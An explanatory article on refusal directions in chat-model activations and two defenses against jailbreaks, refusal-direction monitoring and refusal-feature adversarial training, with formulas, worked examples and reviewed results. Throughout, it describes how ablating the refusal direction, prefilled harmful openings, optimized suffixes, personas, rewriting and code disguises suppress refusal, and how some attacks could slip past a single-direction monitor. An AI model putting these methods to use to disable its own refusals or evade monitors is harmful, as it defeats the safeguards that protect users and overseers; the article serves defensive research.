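# Refusal-direction monitoring and refusal-feature adversarial training as defenses against jailbreaks

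## How a model refuses, and how the refusal direction is measured

Refusal-direction monitoring and refusal-feature adversarial training are two defenses against jailbreaks, which are inputs that lead a chat model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise decline. Both rely on the finding that a model's decision to refuse depends in large part on one measurable direction in its internal activations, and that many jailbreaks work by weakening the signal along that direction. A monitor reads the activations and flags abnormal patterns. Adversarial training removes the signal during training, as an attacker would, so that the model learns to refuse without it.

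### Where a refusal forms

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and writes its answer one token at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token. For each token position, it keeps a vector, usually of several thousand numbers, called the residual stream. This vector starts as a code for the token and then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the vector as input and adds to it. Attention adds information from earlier positions, and a small neural network adds the result of processing each position separately. The value of the vector at one layer and one position is called an activation.

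After pretraining, a model only continues text. Developers then fine-tune it on example conversations and on judgments of its answers until it follows harmless instructions and refuses harmful ones. Training it to refuse harmful instructions is called safety fine-tuning. Chat models also use a template that wraps every message in marker tokens. The markers between the end of the request and the start of the answer matter most here, because at that point the model has processed the whole request but has not generated any of the answer.

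### The formula, with a worked example

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal at exactly those marker tokens. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the activations of each set, for every layer $l$ and every marker position $i$. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

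$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the harmful mean and $\nu$ the harmless mean. Averaging removes much of the variation between requests, such as topic and wording, and leaves what separates the two sets. The formula yields one candidate vector per layer and position. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on separate validation requests. For each model, they chose the vector that best stopped refusal when removed and best caused it when added, with little other change in behavior.

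Suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands, with a harmful mean of (3, 1) and a harmless mean of (1, 1). The refusal direction is the difference, (2, 0), and dividing by its length gives the unit vector (1, 0), written $\hat r$. A request with activation (2.8, 1.5) has a projection of 2.8, the amount of the activation that lies along $\hat r$. Its cosine similarity with $\hat r$, which measures the angle and ignores length, is 2.8 divided by the activation's length of about 3.18, or 0.88.

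To interpret either number, a monitor has to compare it with the values that ordinary requests produce, because even the harmless mean in this example has a cosine of 0.71 with the refusal direction.

Removing the direction is called refusal feature ablation (RFA), and there are two versions. Arditi and colleagues set the component along the direction to zero:

$$x' = x - \hat r \hat r^{\top} x$$

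In the example, zeroing the component turns (2.8, 1.5) into (0, 1.5). Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, instead reset the component to its average value on harmless requests, which gives (1, 1.5). They did this because zeroing may push the activation outside the range of ordinary requests. In the example, harmless requests sit around 1 along this direction, so setting the component to 0 moves the activation past them. Yu and colleagues saw marked performance losses from plain zeroing in early small-scale experiments and suspected this was the cause. They went on to use ablation to disturb the model's activations during training.

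The opposite intervention adds the full vector $r$ to an activation. This moves the harmless mean, (1, 1), to the harmful mean, (3, 1).

Papers that use the name "refusal direction" do not always measure the same vector. Yu and colleagues read the last token of the user's turn and compute a separate direction for every layer. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) contrasts prompts according to whether the model refused them, not according to their content. Its cosine readings come from the last prompt token in Qwen3-8B and the fifth token from the end in Llama-3.1-8B. The token position can also change what the vector represents. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) follows Zhao and colleagues (2025) in applying the same formula at the last token of the request itself, before the marker tokens. This produces a different vector, the harmfulness direction, which tracks whether the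 model represents the content as harmful rather than whether it is about to refuse.

### What happens when researchers remove or add it

A difference between two averages always exists, so finding one proves little. The case for the refusal direction rests on intervention. Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. On 100 harmful instructions the unmodified models refused nearly every time. With the direction ablated at every layer and every token position, refusal rates fell sharply and the models produced unsafe answers. (A list of stock refusal phrases served to count refusals, and a separate classifier, Llama Guard 2, judged whether the answers were safe.)

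Adding the direction at a single layer caused refusals in a test on 100 harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

This is good evidence that the models use the direction, but weaker evidence about what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues say it might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. They also describe their extraction method as a set of heuristics and warn that the result may not extend to larger or proprietary models.

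Later work found that the refusal direction varies with the type of prompt. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts, including harmful requests, requests beyond the model's abilities, requests too incomplete to answer, and harmless requests that only sound dangerous. Cosine similarities between pairs of directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly orthogonal. Adding any of the directions still had nearly the same effect, increasing both refusal of harmful requests and over-refusal, which is refusal of harmless ones. But when the safety direction was ablated, safety refusals collapsed while the models still declined roughly 30 to 50% of the prompts in the incomplete, indeterminate, unsupported and humanizing categories.

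The single direction gives good control over whether a model refuses harmful requests, though it is probably not the whole mechanism. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones in which every direction can mediate refusal, which is a concern for any defense that guards only one direction. It is also unsettled how well a single direction works in models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that such reasoning disrupts simple steering of refusal, but the evidence comes from one model, DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B.

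### Why the first few answer tokens decide so much

The refusal direction is most useful just before the answer begins, and separate research suggests why. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of the answer, a condition they call shallow safety alignment.

Part of Qi and colleagues' evidence comes from models with no safety training. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the 330 requests in a test set called HEx-PHI. When the researchers forced its answers to begin "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate dropped to 2.1%. For the Gemma-7B base model, it dropped from 85.4% to 1.0%. Models already learn in pretraining to continue a refusal once it has begun, so safety training can get most of its effect by changing how answers begin. The researchers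 then compared the next-token probabilities of safety-trained models and their base versions at each position in harmful answers. The probabilities differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less after that.

The arithmetic of the shortcut is simple. Write the probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ as the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest:

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

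Training can reduce the probability of a harmful answer to zero just by preventing compliant openings, even if the model would always continue from such an opening into a harmful answer. Any other way of producing the opening would then still lead to harmful output. When Qi and colleagues started the safety-trained Llama-2-7B's response with the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, the model went on to give harmful output in 42.1% of cases. With 40 tokens, it did so in 57.0%.

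Qi and colleagues suggest that training stops at the opening of a response because of the data. Human writers do not naturally compose examples that begin to comply and then refuse, and reinforcement learning scores only the answers a model actually produces, which by that stage seldom start badly. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds an explanation based on gradients, the signals that tell training how to change the weights. Once a refusal is under way, the base model already predicts the next tokens with confidence, so the gradients are small. The paper shows that if the base model gives the next token a probability above $1 - \epsilon$, the gradient of the next-token probabilities at the start of training stays below $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ bounds how strongly the weights can move the model's raw scores. In the paper's measurements,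 though, those probabilities settled at around 0.5. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ the bound is just $C$, which restricts nothing, so the theorem explains why training tends to stop at the opening better than it explains how strong that tendency is.

Newer models have the same weakness. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that a harmful opening of 25 tokens cut refusal rates from about 100% to below 10% across several open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but its refusal rate fell below 25% with an opening of 100 tokens.

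Deeper training gives partial protection. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. The success rate of attacks that prefilled 5 to 40 tokens of the answer fell from between 42 and 57% to under 5%, but the success rate of optimized suffixes on the same test set fell only from 36.5% to 18.4%. The prefilled openings in that test were also no longer than those in the training examples, which ran to 100 tokens. Zhang and colleagues prefilled 500 tokens and found that a Gemma-2-9B model trained in this way refused 47 to 61% of requests, depending on the test set. The ordinary model refused at most 1.3%, so this is a large improvement, but it is still too low to rely on. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) addresses the problem through the order of the training material, and reports 2.7 times as much suppression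 of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 as standard preference training.

### The attacks that appear in tests

Most evaluations of these defenses draw on the same few families. They differ in what the attacker needs to know or control.

- Optimized suffixes (GCG, for Greedy Coordinate Gradient) append a computed string to the request and require access to the model's weights.
- Rewriting by another model (PAIR) has a second language model rephrase the request, with only the chat interface to work from.
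- Evolved prompts (AutoDAN) come from a genetic algorithm that varies the wording.
- Personas (DAN) ask the model to play a character, again through the chat interface alone.
- Code disguises (CodeAttack) present the request as a programming matter, and also need nothing but the chat interface.
- Prefilled answer openings require control over the start of the model's answer, which anyone running an open-weight model has.

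### How the tests keep score

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. If a detector is running, the attack must also avoid being flagged. ASR depends heavily on the model under attack. Yu and colleagues measured an ASR for AutoDAN of 2% on Llama-3-8B and 77% on Mistral-7B, both with no added defense. A defense's ASR should therefore be reported alongside the ASR of the undefended model.

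The attack success rate (ASR) also depends on how successes are counted. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) asks researchers to state whether "success" means only that the model didn't refuse or that it gave real help toward the harmful goal. It also asks them to state whether the percentage is of individual answers or of requests that succeeded at least once in several tries. This second choice alone can change the conclusion. If each try independently succeeds 5% of the time, ten tries per request give an ASR of 5% when counting answers and about 40% when counting requests. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that one ASR value reflects only one setting of the attack, and that other settings succeed on requests where the best single setting fails.

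Two measures of a detector's performance are the detection rate, which is the share of attacks it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of legitimate inputs it wrongly flags. Both depend on the threshold, the score above which the detector flags an input. Suppose a detector gives four attacks the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and four legitimate requests 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.65 catches 75% of the attacks with no false alarms, and lowering it to 0.35 catches all of them at an FPR of 25%. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a chosen threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In this example, 15 of the 16 pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.94. However, a detector in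 use has to run at some threshold, and one with a high AUROC can still have a poor detection rate at the low FPR a busy service needs.

All of these numbers depend on what the attacker knew. Researchers run static attacks as published, but design adaptive attacks using knowledge of the defense. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) treats adaptive testing as a requirement because attackers have repeatedly broken defenses that looked robust against a fixed set of attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measures the difference in a related field, prompt injection, where hostile instructions sit inside material that the model reads. On Qwen3-4B, the ASR of the most successful attack against each defense averaged 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks reached 50% ASR against some of the defenses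 with the best static scores.

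## What jailbreaks do to the refusal signal

Monitoring and adversarial training are both based on the assumption that jailbreaks succeed by weakening the refusal signal. If an attack works some other way, the monitor has no abnormal signal to detect, and the model has been trained against the wrong kind of perturbation. Experiments support the assumption for several attacks, but they also show that attacks differ in what they suppress, and the published results for PAIR don't fully agree.

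### The shift and restoration experiments

The main evidence for the premise comes from Yu and colleagues. They ran four attacks on 400 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, against Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. Three of the attacks were GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN. The fourth, HumanJailbreaks, is a fixed set of templates that people wrote by hand. The researchers kept only the prompts that worked, using HarmBench's own classifier to decide which those were. For each attack they then averaged the change in activation from the original request $x$ to its attacked version $A(x)$, layer by layer:

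$$s_A^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\left[h^{(l)}(A(x)) - h^{(l)}(x)\right]$$

Here $h^{(l)}$ is the activation at layer $l$ and $D$ is the set of requests. The last step was to compute the cosine similarity between this shift and the reversed refusal direction. A value of 1 would mean the attack moves activations exactly from the harmful side toward the harmless side.

In the two-number example from the previous section, the refusal direction ran along the first number. Suppose an attack moves the average harmful activation from (3, 1) to (1.2, 1.6). The shift is (-1.8, 0.6), and its cosine with the reversed refusal direction is 0.95. Most of the movement is therefore against refusal, although the second number also changes.

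In all three models, the shifts from all four attacks pointed against the refusal direction far more than chance would predict, at every layer except the earliest. To estimate chance, the researchers pooled the harmful and harmless prompts, split them at random and used the difference between the two groups as a comparison direction.

This half of the analysis shows only a correlation, and it is weaker evidence than it looks. The average includes only attacked prompts that the model went on to answer. Chat models refuse nearly all harmful prompts and answer nearly all harmless ones, so the refusal direction, which separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, also separates refused prompts from answered ones. A successful attack could therefore be expected to fall on the "answered" side whatever its mechanism. The lower refusal signal might also be a side effect of an attack that gets its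 harmful answer in some other way.

The restoration experiment tests for that. Yu and colleagues ran the successful prompts again, this time resetting the refusal component at each layer:

$$h' = h - \hat r \hat r^{\top} h + \bar r_D$$

The last term is the average component on the original harmful requests, before any attack. In the example, (1.2, 1.6) becomes (3, 1.6). The refusal component returns to its usual value for harmful requests, and the attack's other changes to the activation remain. Success rates fell sharply for all four attacks, and the researchers describe the attacks as effectively disabled. If the attacks had worked through the rest of the activation, restoring one component shouldn't have stopped them. A reduced refusal component therefore seems to be necessary for these attacks to succeed on these models.

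There are two reasons for caution. The reset uses one average for all requests, so it does not return each request to its own earlier value. Raising the component to the harmful average could also produce refusals regardless of what the attack had done, since Arditi and colleagues had already found that adding the refusal direction makes models refuse harmless requests.

A check on general ability partly addresses this second worry. Llama-3-8B scored 65.9 on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, without the intervention and 65.5 with it. On MT-Bench, which grades open-ended conversation, its score went from 7.24 to 7.07, and the other two models changed about as little. A model that refused everything would have done much worse on MT-Bench. However, the results table labels the intervention "RFA", the name for the opposite operation, but the text cites the restoration formula, so it is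 hard to be sure which of the two produced these scores.

### Recognizing harm is separate from refusing

Yu and colleagues took their results to mean that jailbreaks make harmful requests look harmless to the model. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) challenged that interpretation in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They compared activations in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B at the last token of the request and at the last marker token of the chat template, just before the answer.

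With the normal template, the three models refused 96–100% of a set of plainly harmful requests. Deleting the markers that follow the request lowered the refusal rate to 85.3% for Llama-2-7B, 81.3% for Qwen2-7B and 58.9% for Llama-3-8B. The models apparently form part of the refusal decision while processing those markers, although they still refused most of the requests without them.

To find out what each position encodes, Zhao and colleagues looked at the models' mistakes. Harm and refusal usually go together, so ordinary examples can't separate them, but a harmful request that the model answers can, and so can a harmless request that it refuses. The researchers scored each activation $h$ by which of two averages it resembled more:

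$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

At the last token of the request, the mistakes mostly grouped by content. Harmful requests that the model would go on to answer still had positive scores, and harmless requests that it would refuse had negative ones. At the last marker token the pattern reversed, and the mistakes grouped by what the model was about to do. (In Llama-2-7B the reversal appeared only in the later layers.)

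The harmfulness direction, which comes from the last token of the request, had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the refusal direction in Llama-2-7B. Adding either direction to the activations of harmless requests could cause refusals. In Llama-3-8B, the harmfulness direction did so up to 94% of the time and the refusal direction up to 100%. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models.

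Both directions can cause refusals, so Zhao and colleagues used a task in which the two should have opposite effects. After each request, they added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Perceiving more harm should push the model toward "Certainly", while a stronger tendency to refuse alone should push it toward "No".

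When Qwen2-7B was asked whether harmless requests were harmful, adding the harmfulness direction changed its answers from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not. Subtracting the refusal direction from harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly", which would be very strange if that direction represented harm, since weakening the harm signal should not make the model label a harmless request harmful. For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Other models and other wordings of the question gave similar results.

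This is the best evidence that the two directions have different functions. It comes from models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and Zhao and colleagues call it an existence proof because larger models may encode the two differently.

With scores averaged over all layers, GCG suffixes and jailbreak templates generally made the refusal score negative, but the harmfulness score stayed high in some cases. In those cases, the model still represented the request as harmful but answered anyway. Persuasion, which rephrases the request as an argument for complying, in some cases made the harmfulness score negative too.

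Zhao and colleagues argue that jailbroken prompts may resemble harmless ones at the end of the template simply because the model accepts both. The shift experiment's restoration result still holds, but their argument suggests that the reset restored the model's tendency to refuse rather than its recognition of harm.

If a model often still recognizes a harmful request after a jailbreak, a detector can use that recognition. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector, Latent Guard, which flags a prompt when its average harmfulness score is above zero. It needs no second model, but it does need 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples to compute the averages. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter classifier, on static attacks that had succeeded. The table gives the share of cases each detector classified correctly. The last column covers harmless requests that the models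 had wrongly refused, so a detector is correct there when it doesn't flag the request.

| Model | Detector | GCG suffixes | Persuasion | Templates | Refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Latent Guard | 100% | 41.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B | Llama Guard 3 | 100% | 0% | 76.0% | 84.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Latent Guard | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100% | 78.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Llama Guard 3 | 99.2% | 6.8% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
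| Qwen2-7B | Latent Guard | 100% | 75.0% | 53.5% | 91.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | Llama Guard 3 | 97.8% | 17.8% | 91.4% | 50.0% |

Latent Guard did worst on persuasion in both Llama models, as expected of a detector that depends on the model recognizing harm. It scored 53.5% on templates in Qwen2-7B, so the signal isn't equally reliable everywhere. The detector can also fail on requests unlike its examples, possibly because the harmfulness direction varies with the kind of harm. In Qwen2-7B, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions.

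The harmfulness signal held up well against fine-tuning. After training on up to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests, the model began to accept new harmful requests, but its harmfulness scores on them barely changed.

### DAN, PAIR and CodeAttack suppress different things

Chua and colleagues measured where successful jailbreaks fall along the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They computed the directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions are most alike around layer 12, where a reading would hardly distinguish them, and diverge in layers 20 to 28. The researchers took their main readings at layer 27.

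The three attacks landed in different places in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Attack | Harmfulness signal at the prompt | Refusal signal at the prompt | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN (persona) | active | suppressed | strong |
| PAIR (rewriting by another model) | negative | active | strong |
| CodeAttack (code disguise) | near zero | suppressed | weak to moderate |

With DAN prompts, as Zhao and colleagues found with GCG and templates, the model represents the request as harmful but shows little sign of refusing. PAIR prompts scored lower on harmfulness than ordinary harmless prompts across nearly all layers. CodeAttack prompts were hard to distinguish from harmless ones on either harmfulness or refusal.

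Yu and colleagues found that PAIR moved Llama-3-8B's activations against the refusal direction, whereas Chua and colleagues found the refusal direction active under PAIR in Llama-3.1-8B. Both can be true if PAIR lowers the refusal signal without eliminating it, because Yu's team measured the change from the original request, while Chua's team measured where the attacked prompt ended up. For example, if the refusal component falls from 3 to 2 and harmless requests sit at 1, the activations have moved against refusal but the signal is still clearly active. The model might then comply because 2 is too low to trigger refusal, which would also explain why restoring the full value stopped PAIR.

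Another possible explanation is the token position. Yu and colleagues describe the position they used as the last token of the user's turn, which Zhao and colleagues take to mean the end of the template. If it was instead the end of the request, the measured direction would be closer to the harmfulness direction, which PAIR does suppress. Neither paper settles this. Chua and colleagues also state in their summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction at the prompt, although their own reading of PAIR shows it active.

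DAN and PAIR prompts differed less clearly in Qwen-2.5-7B than in Llama. In Qwen, both had moderate to high readings on both axes, though DAN prompts were closer to ordinary harmful requests. CodeAttack prompts overlapped with harmless prompts in both models.

The claim of a universal mechanism is therefore too broad. Restoring the refusal component stopped the four attacks in the original experiment, so all four may well work only when the refusal signal is too weak. But attacks seem to produce that weak signal in different ways. With DAN, the model detects the harm but this does not lead to refusal, whereas with CodeAttack it seems to barely detect the harm at all.

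A monitor that looks for recognized harm without a matching refusal signal has something to detect in a DAN prompt, at least in Llama, but almost nothing in a CodeAttack prompt. Training a model to refuse without its refusal component could likewise help more when there is some other sign of harm the model can still use.

### The signals return once the answer is under way

Chua and colleagues then asked whether a model that missed the harm in a prompt also misses it in its own answer. For this they needed new directions, computed from answer tokens. They collected refusals of harmful requests, harmful answers and ordinary helpful answers, and averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of each. Since the models normally refuse harmful requests, the researchers ablated the refusal direction to obtain the harmful answers. The two answer-side directions are:

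$$v_{\text{harm}} \propto \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{benign}}, \qquad v_{\text{ref}} \propto \bar h_{\text{refusal}} - \bar h_{\text{harmful}}$$

The harmfulness direction comes from comparing harmful answers with helpful ones. The refusal direction comes from comparing refusal with compliance when both requests are harmful, so the content of the requests largely cancels out.

In both models, the answers to successful DAN and PAIR prompts showed strong signals along both directions and grouped with the continuations of ordinary harmful requests. For PAIR in Llama-3.1-8B, this means the model detected harm in the answer after failing to detect it in the request. Chua and colleagues conclude that the refusal signal arrives too late to change the answer. This agrees with Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens. However, the analysis only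 measured the signals and did not test whether strengthening them partway through an answer would make the model stop.

The strong refusal signal is also odd because the answer-side refusal direction points away from harmful answers by construction, yet the harmful answers that DAN and PAIR produced score high on it. The measurement method may partly explain this. The researchers computed the directions from 32-token averages but plotted each attack at the token where its signal peaked, because different attacks show harm and refusal at different points in the answer. The plot therefore shows every signal at its strongest, and a monitor that reads one fixed position would pick up a weaker signal.

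CodeAttack remained hard to detect. Chua and colleagues describe its answer-side signals as moderate in their main analysis, but later as grouped with those of harmless answers. The refusal reading was negative in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B and near zero in Qwen-2.5-7B. Llama did show a visible harmfulness reading, so the model partly detected harmful content that it had missed in the prompt.

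These readings are a reason to monitor the answer as well as the prompt. The harm in a PAIR request may become visible only once the model is writing the answer, though by then the model has already written part of it and the system has to stop or withhold it.

### Refusal has more than one direction

The work described so far measures refusal along a single direction, the difference between two average activations. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for other directions by starting from a random vector and adjusting it by gradient descent to meet three goals: ablating it should make the model answer harmful requests, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it should leave answers to harmless requests unchanged.

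The optimized directions controlled refusal about as well as the difference-in-means direction, with fewer side effects. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, Qwen2.5-14B scored 70.8 with no intervention, 63.3 with the difference-in-means direction ablated, and 67.9 with the optimized direction ablated.

The researchers then looked for whole regions of directions that work. Given perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$, they considered every combination

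$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

with at least one coefficient above zero. This set is a cone. In two dimensions it is the quarter of the plane between two perpendicular arrows, and the claim is that every arrow in that quarter controls refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found such cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 families. They checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. The weakest samples became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, especially in smaller models, so the five-dimensional cones are less solid evidence than the two-dimensional ones.

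A cone could still reflect a single mechanism seen from several angles. Perpendicular vectors are not necessarily independent, because later layers mix them. When the researchers ablated a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, the model's activation along the difference in means also fell in later layers. They therefore set a stricter condition. Two directions $u$ and $w$ are representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other unchanged at every layer:

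$$\cos(x^{(l)}, u) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(w)}, u), \qquad \cos(x^{(l)}, w) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(u)}, w)$$

Several directions nearly met this condition and still affected refusal far more than random vectors did, although each new one the search found was weaker. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating more of these directions together steadily raised the attack success rate, and ablating four or more raised it above the rate from ablating the difference-in-means direction. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such gain, which suggests that the independent directions capture different parts of how the model refuses.

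Prompts can also change activation along these directions. Suffixes computed with access to the model's weights greatly reduced activation along the first independent direction and jailbroke the model in 36% of cases.

The number of directions that control refusal is uncertain. Wollschläger and colleagues optimized every direction toward the same target answers, which they generated using the difference-in-means direction. This may have biased the search toward similar mechanisms, and they say other regions controlling refusal could exist.

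A monitor that reads one direction may still detect an attack on a perpendicular direction, because suppressing that direction can lower the monitored signal in later layers. Independent directions are a greater concern because an attack that suppressed only those could weaken refusal while barely changing the monitor's reading.

With adversarial training, extra refusal directions could help or hurt. A model trained to refuse with one direction removed may learn to spread the decision over the others, which would make it harder to attack. Or it may come to depend on a different direction, and an attacker who finds that direction can attack the model as easily as before. Researchers can't distinguish these outcomes from the geometry alone, so they have to attack the trained models again.

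## ReFAT: training a model to refuse with its refusal feature removed

Yu and colleagues found that restoring the refusal component stops jailbreaks, and they built refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) on that finding. ReFAT trains the model to refuse harmful requests without its refusal component, so the model has to learn another way to distinguish them from harmless ones. Attacks that weaken the original component should then have less effect.

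### Replacing the search for a disturbance

Adversarial training usually alternates between an attack and a repair. For each training example, a search looks for the disturbance that does the most damage, and the training step then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well in spite of it. When the disturbance is a change to the activations, the goal is

$$\max_\theta \; \operatorname{mean}_x \Big( \min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; z(h_x + \delta) \Big)$$

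$h_x$ is the activations on a harmful request $x$, and $\delta$ is a disturbance of length at most $\epsilon$. The score $z$ measures how strongly the model favors a refusal over a compliant answer. The inner minimum is the score under the attacker's best disturbance, and training chooses weights $\theta$ that keep this score high.

Yu and colleagues compared ReFAT with three methods that run a search. R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense) trains the model on a pool of adversarial prompts that it keeps updating with GCG. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) uses gradients to find changes to the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer. Latent adversarial training (LAT) does the same to the residual stream, looking for changes that make harmful answers more likely. All three run the model many times for each training step. ReFAT skips the search and always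 removes the refusal direction, which takes only two averages to compute.

### The training loop

The training data consists of 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless conversations with helpful answers. Yu and colleagues added 150 requests from XSTest that sound dangerous but are harmless, with answers written by Llama-3-8B. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of harmful requests and a batch of harmless ones.
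2. At every fourth step, run the model on 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests and recompute the refusal direction for each layer.
3. With probability 0.5, remove the refusal direction from the activations on the harmful requests.
4. Update the weights so that refusals become more likely on the harmful requests and helpful answers more likely on the harmless ones.

ReFAT regularly recomputes the refusal direction because the activations change as the weights do, and an old direction would soon stop matching the model. During training, it does not ablate the direction from activations on harmless requests. After training, the model runs without any ablation.

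With $D_r$ for the harmful requests and their refusals, $D_u$ for the harmless requests and their answers, $R$ for the refusal directions of all layers and $p$ for the probability of ablation, the loss is

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L}(\theta) = &-p\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\left[\log f_\theta(y \mid x, H(x) - R)\right] \\ &-(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\left[\log f_\theta(y \mid x, H(x))\right] \\ &-\mathbb{E}_{D_u}\left[\log f_\theta(y \mid x, H(x))\right]\end{aligned}$$

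The top line trains the model to refuse with the feature removed, the middle line trains it to refuse with the feature in place, and the bottom line is ordinary training on harmless requests. Setting $p$ to zero gives plain refusal training on the same data, a useful control.

Yu and colleagues tried four values of $p$ on 40 requests and found that 0.5 gave the best balance between safety with and without an attack. Ablating the last 50% or 75% of the layers usually gave the most stable training, so they ablated from layer 8 of 32 onward in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and from layer 7 of 28 in Gemma-7B. They trained with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns small additions to them. One pass through the data was enough, and further passes raised the average ASR, which they attributed to overfitting.

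When ablating the refusal feature during training, Yu and colleagues left out the last term of their reset formula, the average on harmless requests, because computing it slowed training and it brought little improvement in preliminary experiments.

The paper is unclear about exactly what the training ablation does. The text describes it as the reset formula without its last term, which would be a projection that sets the refusal component to zero, but the loss and the pseudocode subtract the whole vector $R$. In the two-number example from the first section, the refusal direction was (2, 0) and the harmless mean was (1, 1). Projection would move a request at (2.8, 1.5) to (0, 1.5), while subtraction would move it to (0.8, 1.5). Subtraction leaves the request close to the harmless mean, so the missing term would hardly be necessary.

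Subtraction and zeroing differ even more over many layers, because each layer passes its result to the next. Repeated subtraction could push an activation further at every layer, whereas a component that is already zero mostly stays at zero. The paper also defines $H(x)$ as the activations at the last token of the user's turn, which leaves it unclear whether training ablates other positions too. Anyone who reimplements ReFAT has to choose which operation to use and which positions to apply it to.

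### How close ablation comes to the worst case

Skipping the search makes sense only if ablating the refusal feature is nearly as damaging as the disturbance a search would find. Yu and colleagues claim that it is, based on a ranking test. For each HarmBench request that a model refused, they added 100 disturbances of length 1 to the residual stream, one at a time, and measured the score $z$ for each. Ninety-nine were random vectors and one was the refusal direction. Refusal directions from the last few layers ranked close to the most damaging of the 100.

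Doing more damage than random vectors is a weak test of whether ablation is close to the worst case. Llama-3-8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so a random vector has a typical cosine of only about 0.016 with any given direction. If damage were proportional to the component along the true worst-case direction, a vector with a cosine of just 0.1 to that direction would do more damage than practically every random one, but only a tenth of the possible damage. A fair test would compare ablation with a disturbance found by gradient search, which LAT and CAT already compute.

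The formulas for the test also conflict with the text, which clearly describes an attack on safety. As printed, they add the refusal direction to the activations, which should make refusal more likely. They also define $z$ as one log probability divided by another, a ratio that falls as refusal becomes more likely. Taken literally, a high rank would therefore show that the vector strengthens refusal. These are probably notation errors, but they make the result harder to check.

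Work on refusal cones suggests that ablating a single direction is not the worst-case attack. In Gemma-2-2B, Wollschläger and colleagues sampled several vectors from a cone and kept the one that worked best on each prompt. The attack success rate rose with the number of dimensions in the cone, up to four. Different prompts apparently have different weak points, and ablating one shared direction can't exploit them all. ReFAT may still be a good defense, but the evidence for it has to come from how well the trained models resist attacks.

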